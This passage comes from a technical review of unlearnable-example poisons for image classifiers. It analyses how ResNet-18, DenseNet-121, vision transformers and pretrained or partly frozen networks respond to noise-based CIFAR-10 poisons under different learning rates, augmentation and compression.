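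Other results support this explanation. Retraining only the last layer raised the accuracy of Sandoval-Segura and colleagues' error-maximising network from 7.96% to nearly 70%, as one would expect if the features were sound but attached to the wrong classes. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* notes that a network trained on SEP maps one class to another, and so argues against judging a poison by how far it lowers accuracy. It proposes that a truly unlearnable dataset should leave a network guessing at random. By that standard, the 8.94% accuracy under SEP is a sign that the network has learned something.

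The simplest check would be to tabulate which classes a network trained on an error-maximising poison assigns to the clean images of each class. If the poison adds dog features to cat images, the network should classify clean dogs as cats. If the poison used the same wrong class for every image of a given true class, then relabelling the network's ten outputs would almost undo the poison's effect without retraining.

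### Flat losses and other tasks

Ye, Su and Qian (2025), in *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?*, look for the explanation in the training process itself. They consider the loss landscape, meaning the training loss as a function of the network's parameters. Where the landscape is flat, changing the parameters hardly affects the loss, so the network learns little from each step. Their measure of this, sharpness-aware learnability, takes the parameters θ of one layer, holds the others fixed, and finds the largest change in loss within a small distance:

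SAL(θ) = max over ‖*v*‖ ≤ ε of |*L*(θ + *v*) − *L*(θ)|.

Ye and colleagues call a parameter "learnable" if this value exceeds a threshold set on clean training. The unlearnable distance is the average number of learnable parameters in poisoned training divided by the number in clean training, so a lower value is supposed to mean a more unlearnable dataset. On CIFAR-10 it was 0.157 for the one-pixel shortcut, 0.187 for error-minimising noise, 0.343 for the synthetic noise and 0.464 for REM. For targeted error-maximising noise it was 1.639, so the network had more learnable parameters than in clean training. Ye and colleagues conclude that this poison isn't a true unlearnable example, because the network keeps learning wrong features from it. Their conclusion agrees with the evidence above.

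The flat landscape may not be an alternative to the usual account, though, because it could be a consequence of learning the noise as a shortcut instead of an independent cause of failure. Once the noise predicts every label, the training loss is close to zero, and small changes to the parameters will usually leave it there.

The measure can also be too high or too low for the accuracy observed. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the synthetic noise left a network with 4.40% accuracy but an unlearnable distance of 1.796. Adversarial training lowered the distance for error-minimising noise from 0.187 to 0.120. This should mean that the data became harder to learn from, but the other papers found that adversarial training restores most of the accuracy on this poison.

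Ye and colleagues trained a single linear layer with 12 inputs on an artificial ten-class problem, using a version of the one-pixel shortcut as the poison. As it moved through the loss landscape, the model first approached the optimum for the clean problem and then drifted away. Even this tiny model seems to have learned something about the clean problem before it came to rely on the shortcut, much like the ResNet-18s trained on AR and random noise.

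They trained a shared ResNet on four tasks at once, using Taskonomy, a dataset in which every image has labels for many tasks. The four were classifying the scene, finding keypoints, estimating depth and dividing the image into segments. Their most surprising result is that error-minimising noise, the one-pixel shortcut and AR hardly reduced performance on any of these tasks, including scene classification. They present these results in charts without exact figures.

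Ye and colleagues suggest that the tasks conflict, so no single perturbation can lower the loss on all of them, and that the noise may be too fragile. Another possible explanation, based on the corrected version of the usual account, is that a network can use a shortcut to predict a class label but not a depth map. The other tasks would then force the shared layers to learn the pictures, as clean images do in a partly poisoned dataset. This doesn't explain why the part of the network that classifies scenes didn't use the noise. Testing that part on the noise alone would show whether it learned the noise as well as the pictures, or never learned the noise.

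A poison might also work by raising the Bayes error, the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve on the data. Images from different classes would then overlap so much that even an ideal classifier would confuse them. The poisons in Appendix D.3 instead make the classes easier to separate. Networks classified at least 99.97% of held-out poisoned images correctly, so the Bayes error on poisoned data is probably no more than about 0.03%. The usual budget also leaves little room to raise it. Each pixel can change by at most 8/255, so two images can become identical only if they already differ by no more than 16/255 at every pixel, and photographs of different things are almost never that similar. A poison that did raise the Bayes error this way would contain no learnable noise, so its network would score poorly on both the noise alone and clean images.

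## Does the result depend on the network and how it is trained?

Every score in Appendix D.3 comes from a ResNet-18 trained from random weights on CIFAR-10 with an initial learning rate of 0.1. Whether another network learns the same noise can depend on its architecture, its starting weights, the learning rate and any changes to the images before training.

In the four-pixel example, suppose the first layer averages the first two pixels and the last two, and training can't change it. The noise (+0.03, −0.03, +0.03, −0.03) averages to (0, 0), so the later layers receive (0.80, 0.80) for a bright class 1 picture and (0.80, 0.20) for a class 2 picture, with or without the noise. The network can therefore only learn to compare the halves. It would classify clean pictures perfectly but do no better than chance on the noise alone, whereas a network with a trainable first layer could score 100%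 on the same noise. A coarser noise, such as (+0.03, +0.03, −0.03, −0.03), would still reach the later layers after averaging.

### Five networks and four learning rates

Zhu and colleagues trained five networks on nine poisoned versions of CIFAR-10. WRN34-10 is a wider and deeper relative of ResNet-18. In DenseNet-121, each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block. Each cell of the table gives two clean accuracies in per cent. One is the final accuracy after 100 passes at an initial learning rate of 0.1. The other is the highest accuracy reached at any point in four runs, which had initial learning rates of 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001.

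| Poison | ResNet-18 | VGG16 | WRN34-10 | Vision transformer | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random(C) | 11.02 / 79.30 | 10.32 / 69.47 | 9.95 / 81.84 | 55.71 / 58.10 | 80.63 / 80.78 |
| Region-4 | 13.90 / 32.06 | 10.69 / 35.48 | 19.43 / 34.09 | 21.79 / 30.13 | 23.59 / 34.15 |
| Region-16 | 19.86 / 35.81 | 10.84 / 31.29 | 10.12 / 39.64 | 21.43 / 31.00 | 20.90 / 44.67 |
| Err-min(S) | 10.09 / 40.80 | 9.43 / 45.20 | 10.10 / 35.84 | 10.35 / 56.64 | 10.05 / 47.81 |
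| Err-min(C) | 10.01 / 49.03 | 10.00 / 51.24 | 10.31 / 38.04 | 26.22 / 63.42 | 11.61 / 48.37 |
| Error-maximising | 7.19 / 62.03 | 8.21 / 62.40 | 8.39 / 50.70 | 64.15 / 64.21 | 39.77 / 68.28 |
| NTGA | 11.23 / 45.01 | 10.82 / 46.75 | 13.58 / 44.70 | 30.66 / 54.11 | 36.23 / 48.24 |
| AR | 17.18 / 65.70 | 14.29 / 67.34 | 16.51 / 66.23 | 45.97 / 67.30 | 82.51 / 82.65 |
| REM | 25.30 / 41.53 | 24.25 / 45.39 | 21.56 / 38.08 | 19.17 / 50.08 | 27.94 / 48.55 |

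Zhu and colleagues write that most poisons reduce accuracy to about chance at the usual learning rate of 0.1. That fits the results for VGG16, ResNet-18 and WRN34-10, whose accuracy ended below 15% in 20 of 27 cases. Accuracy for DenseNet-121 and the vision transformer ended below 15% in only 3 of 18 cases.

DenseNet-121 ended at 80.63% on Random(C) and 82.51% on AR, almost exactly its best scores, so it needed neither a lower learning rate nor early stopping. Both are among the poisons whose noise the ResNet-18 in Appendix D.3 classified without error. Zhu and colleagues ran the noise test only on ResNet-18, so DenseNet-121 might have ignored the noise or learned both the noise and the pictures.

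The coarseness of the noise may partly explain this. Random(C) and AR noise vary from pixel to pixel, while the region noises, on which DenseNet-121 ended below 24%, are much coarser. The original DenseNet-121 was designed for larger photographs and shrinks the image in its first few layers. If Zhu and colleagues used that version, it would have had more trouble picking up fine noise, much like the four-pixel network that averages its input. But DenseNet-121 still ended at 10.05% on Err-min(S), so not all sample-wise noise is lost this way.

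The vision transformer is harder to judge because the table has no row for clean training data. Its highest score on any poison was 67.30%, so it could presumably reach at least that on clean images, but perhaps not much more. Its scores of 64.15% on error-maximising noise and 55.71% on Random(C) may therefore be most of what it could reach on clean data. A ResNet-18, which reaches about 95% on clean data, scored 7.19% and 11.02% on the same two poisons.

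Err-min(S) was the only poison that left all five networks near 10%, although its helper network was probably a ResNet-18. Of the scores in Appendix D.3, those for Err-min(S) are the most likely to apply to other architectures, if any do.

Results also vary between datasets. On CIFAR-100 with Random(C), a ResNet-18 ended at 53.59% accuracy on clean images and a WRN34-10 at 2.42%, while *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* reports 1.30% for class-wise random noise. ResNet-18 can evidently learn this noise, since one classified at least 97.62% of the poisoned CIFAR-100 images correctly in the shift test, which used no cropping or mirroring. Cropping may explain part of the difference, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the WRN34-10 was trained with the same procedure and still failed on clean images. If cropping moves images by up to four pixels in each direction, as is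 usual for CIFAR, each pattern can appear in 81 positions, or 162 with mirroring. With 100 classes, the network would have to recognise 16,200 versions.

### Learning rate and early stopping

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues also measured the peak accuracy of a ResNet-18 over 100 passes, but only at an initial learning rate of 0.1. The table compares their peaks with the best results from the four learning rates.

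| Poison | Peak at one rate | Best over four rates |
|---|---|---|
| Random, class-wise | 66.58 | 79.30 |
| Region-4 | 24.51 | 32.06 |
| Region-16 | 24.54 | 35.81 |
| Err-min(S) | 33.77 | 40.80 |
| Err-min(C) | 33.22 | 49.03 |
| Error-maximising | 57.30 | 62.03 |

Trying four learning rates gave a higher peak for every poison, by 5 to 16 points. The two papers generated their noise separately and lowered the learning rate at different times, so the learning rate may not explain the whole gap. But the learning curves in Zhu and colleagues' paper also show much higher peaks at a rate of 0.0001 than at 0.01.

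Some of this increase may come from how often the experimenters measured accuracy. At a high learning rate, a network can learn the pictures and then switch to the noise within a single pass, so a measurement at the end of the pass would miss the peak accuracy. At a low learning rate, this takes many passes, so at least one measurement is likely to fall near the peak.

Early stopping can take advantage of these peaks only if the validation images are clean. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues call it an essentially passive defence, because people ordinarily keep the version of a network with the highest validation accuracy even if they don't suspect a poison. But if the validation images are poisoned, accuracy on them rises as the network learns the noise, so this practice favours a version that relies on the noise.

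A small clean set would be enough to choose a stopping point. With 500 images, the random error in an accuracy near 50% is about two percentage points, far less than the gap between 79.30% and 11.02%. Zhu and colleagues picked their best results using clean test accuracy itself, so those results are slightly optimistic. A network stopped at its peak accuracy may also respond differently to the noise, and Appendix D.3 reports only one set of scores for each poison.

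### Stronger changes to the training images

The networks in Appendix D.3 trained with ordinary cropping and mirroring. Zhu and colleagues also trained their two-layer network with stronger augmentation from contrastive learning, which rescales the crops, alters the colours and turns some images grey. This reduced the network's fit to 27.41% of clean images and 27.28% of Err-min(S) images. By this measure, noise that had been almost perfectly learnable became no easier to learn than the clean images.

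A ResNet-18 trained on Err-min(S) with the strong augmentation reached 75.62% clean accuracy, compared with 10.09% under ordinary cropping and mirroring. Zhu and colleagues also varied the strength of the colour and greyscale changes. They report no result for zero strength, where only the rescaled crops and mirroring would remain.

| Strength | Region-16 | Err-min(S) | REM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 46.95 | 44.69 | 63.72 |
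| 0.4 | 59.53 | 66.77 | 72.19 |
| 0.6 | 69.68 | 72.63 | 78.44 |
| 0.8 | 74.30 | 73.22 | 80.55 |
| 1.0 | 77.20 | 75.62 | 79.21 |

Even at a strength of 0.2, accuracy on Err-min(S) was more than four times the 10.09% from ordinary training. The rescaled crops may explain much of that increase. The networks with strong augmentation also trained for 200 passes instead of 100.

The noise probably still had some effect at full strength. The same training reached 90.84% on EntF, a poison aimed at adversarial training that does little harm in ordinary training, so the result for Err-min(S) is at least 15 points below what this procedure can achieve. Results from the two-layer network, which could hardly fit even the clean images, did not show this remaining effect.

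Error-maximising noise was the most resistant, with accuracy rising only from 7.19% to 56.96%. One possible explanation is that this noise contains real features of other classes, which augmentation for image recognition has to preserve.

### Starting from pretrained weights

All of these networks started from random weights. *When Priors Backfire* (March 2026) instead trains all layers of networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, using poisoned data and a learning rate of 0.001. The table gives clean accuracy for ResNet-18. GUE is a poison whose noise comes from a generator network, and BAIT is the paper's own poison. The figures for pretrained networks are averages over five runs.

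| Training data | CIFAR-10, random start | CIFAR-10, pretrained | CIFAR-100, pretrained | SVHN, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | – | 84.10 | 55.73 | 90.96 |
| Error-minimising | 16.42 | 61.82 | 55.53 | 37.55 |
| TUE | 10.67 | 82.72 | 55.20 | 41.15 |
| REM | 15.18 | 74.46 | 55.22 | 76.45 |
| Yu's synthetic noise | 13.54 | 54.20 | 36.98 | 38.91 |
| GUE | 13.25 | 23.17 | 54.09 | 39.68 |
| BAIT | 10.18 | 14.40 | 20.77 | 14.37 |

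Pretraining removed almost all of TUE's effect on CIFAR-10. With error-minimising noise, accuracy rose by 45 points but stayed 22 points below the clean result, and GUE remained nearly as effective as without pretraining. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, most of these poisons remained very harmful. The paper's claim that pretraining nullifies the protection therefore doesn't hold for some of its own results. The choice of pretrained network also affected accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with GUE, ResNet-18 reached 23.17% and ResNet-50 reached 71.42%.

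The low learning rate may explain part of the recovery, since low rates raised the peaks so much in Zhu and colleagues' experiments. The paper's experiment that replaced pretrained layers with randomly initialised ones, a few at a time, is a better test of the starting weights. Clean accuracy on the poisoned data fell steadily as fewer pretrained layers remained.

Accuracy wasn't consistently higher when the pretraining data seemed better suited to the new task. For error-minimising noise on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 61.82% after pretraining on ImageNet, 48.58% after CIFAR-100 and 28.33% after SVHN. But for the same poison on CIFAR-100, accuracy was 62.57% after pretraining on SVHN and only 33.67% after CIFAR-10. The comparison doesn't include clean scores for these networks, so it's hard to tell how much of the variation comes from the poison.

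Processing the images had mixed effects on pretrained networks. Light JPEG compression, at quality 90, raised accuracy on GUE from 23.17% to 60.94%. At quality 10, accuracy was 74.46% on error-minimising data and 73.95% on clean data, so the compression removed the poison's effect along with some image detail. Cutout, which hides a square patch of each image, lowered accuracy on error-minimising data from 61.82% to 51.60%. Hiding a patch may remove an important part of the object, while the noise elsewhere in the image still identifies the class.

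### Freezing the early layers

Someone using a pretrained network may also freeze some of its layers, so that training changes only the rest. *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*, from May 2026, varies which of a ResNet-18's four main blocks are frozen. The table gives clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, and its last row is for a network trained from random weights.

| Frozen blocks | Clean | Error-minimising | NTGA | REM | AR |
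|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 90.54 | 64.93 | 67.12 | 45.76 | 79.27 |
| 1 only | 95.21 | 55.48 | 29.34 | 29.38 | 33.61 |
| 2 only | 95.37 | 49.74 | 24.55 | 29.91 | 14.59 |
| 3 and 4 | 93.42 | 43.15 | 14.57 | 24.83 | 12.41 |
| None, random start | 93.40 | 18.47 | 11.83 | 17.25 | 13.91 |

Freezing the first two blocks weakened all four poisons the most. The difference was largest for AR, where accuracy was 79.27% with the first two blocks frozen and 12.41% with the last two frozen. Freezing only block 1 or only block 2 had a much smaller effect on AR. One explanation is that a single trainable early block can still learn filters that detect the noise, whereas blocks 3 and 4 receive a coarser version of the image, in which the noise's fine structure is harder to find.

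The paper explains the results by describing the frozen early layers as a semantic filter. Let Φ(*x*) be the output of these layers for a picture *x*. For faint noise δ,

Φ(*x* + δ) ≈ Φ(*x*) + ∇Φ(*x*) · δ.

The gradient ∇Φ(*x*) measures how the output changes with each pixel. If the layers respond mainly to the smooth structure of natural images, noise that varies rapidly from pixel to pixel makes the last term small. The paper's frequency measurements fit this account. Photographs have most of their energy in smooth, low-frequency patterns, and the poisons are relatively stronger at middle and high frequencies.

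It also compares the early layers' outputs for clean and poisoned images and finds a cosine similarity above 0.98 in the first two blocks. This doesn't show that the layers filter out the noise, because the images themselves are even more similar. Noise at 8/255 is only about 6% as strong as a typical CIFAR-10 image, which gives a similarity of about 0.998. A similarity of 0.98 corresponds to a change of about 20%, so the layers could have amplified the noise threefold and the similarity would still be above 0.98.

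The paper's second measure, the perturbation transfer rate, is more convincing:

‖Φ(*x* + δ) − Φ(*x*)‖ / ‖Φ(*x*)‖.

This relative change grows from layer to layer in networks trained from scratch on poisoned data, but stays small in pretrained networks with frozen early layers. A small change can still be enough to identify the class, since linear models detect most of these noises in raw images despite their 6% strength. Fitting a linear model to the frozen layers' response to the noise would show whether those layers preserve the class information.

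Early filtering also can't explain all of the benefit from pretrained weights. With blocks 3 and 4 frozen and the early blocks trainable, accuracy on error-minimising data was still 43.15%, compared with 18.47% from a random start. The table has no row for a pretrained network with every layer trainable, which would separate the effect of the starting weights from the effect of freezing. *When Priors Backfire* reports such networks, and its 74.46% on REM is higher than the 45.76% here with two blocks frozen. A difference in learning rates could explain this, because large training steps can overwrite pretrained features.

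*Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* adds small classifiers to the early layers during pretraining to strengthen the suspected filter. These classifiers push the early layers towards features that identify the class. When the weight on this objective was raised from 1 to 7, accuracy rose from 66.47% to 80.57% on error-minimising CIFAR-10 and from 63.88% to 73.12% on AR. This agrees with the filter explanation, but the comparison has no clean-data scores, so the stronger objective may just have produced better features.

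The filter doesn't block every noise. In the paper, noise computed on a helper with particular pretrained weights held accuracy to 28.19% in a network with the same weights and its first two blocks frozen. With other pretrained weights, accuracy rose to 45% or more. So whether a noise works on a network can depend on the network's starting weights, even when the architecture is the same.

### Clean accuracy doesn't show whether the noise was learned

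Neither 2026 paper measures noise learnability directly. Both evaluate poisons by clean test accuracy, and neither reports a fine-tuned network's predictions on the noise alone or after noises are swapped between classes. The transfer rate in *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* measures how much the noise changes a network's features, but not whether the network can identify the noise's class.

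High clean accuracy shows that a network uses the pictures, but the network may also have learned the noise. The pretrained ResNet-18 that reached 82.72% on TUE could therefore have a noise-only accuracy anywhere from 10% to 100%. The one trained on error-minimising noise probably learned something from the noise, because its clean accuracy was 22 points lower than after training on clean data.

BAIT comes close to including a swap test, but as part of making the poison. It first trains a pretrained helper on pictures with their own class's noise. It then adjusts the noise δⱼ for class *j* to reduce

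L(*f*(*x*ᵢ + δⱼ), *y*ⱼ),

where *x*ᵢ is a picture from a different class *i*, *f* is the helper, and L is its loss for the noise's label *y*ⱼ. This loss is low when the helper follows the noise on a swapped image, which is the behaviour that Zhu and colleagues measured in Appendix D.3. During this process, the helper's accuracy on poisoned training images kept rising while its accuracy on their clean versions fell towards chance. Pretrained networks can therefore come to depend on noise designed for that purpose. *When Priors Backfire* still reports only clean accuracy for the networks later trained on BAIT.

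The scores near 100% in Appendix D.3 thus apply to a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 with one learning-rate schedule and ordinary cropping and mirroring. They don't show how a DenseNet-121, a pretrained network or a ResNet-18 with stronger augmentation would respond to the same noise. Each of those would need its own noise-only and swap tests. DenseNet-121 trained on Random(C) or AR would be a good place to start, because it recognises clean pictures well, whereas the same training left the ResNet-18 close to chance.
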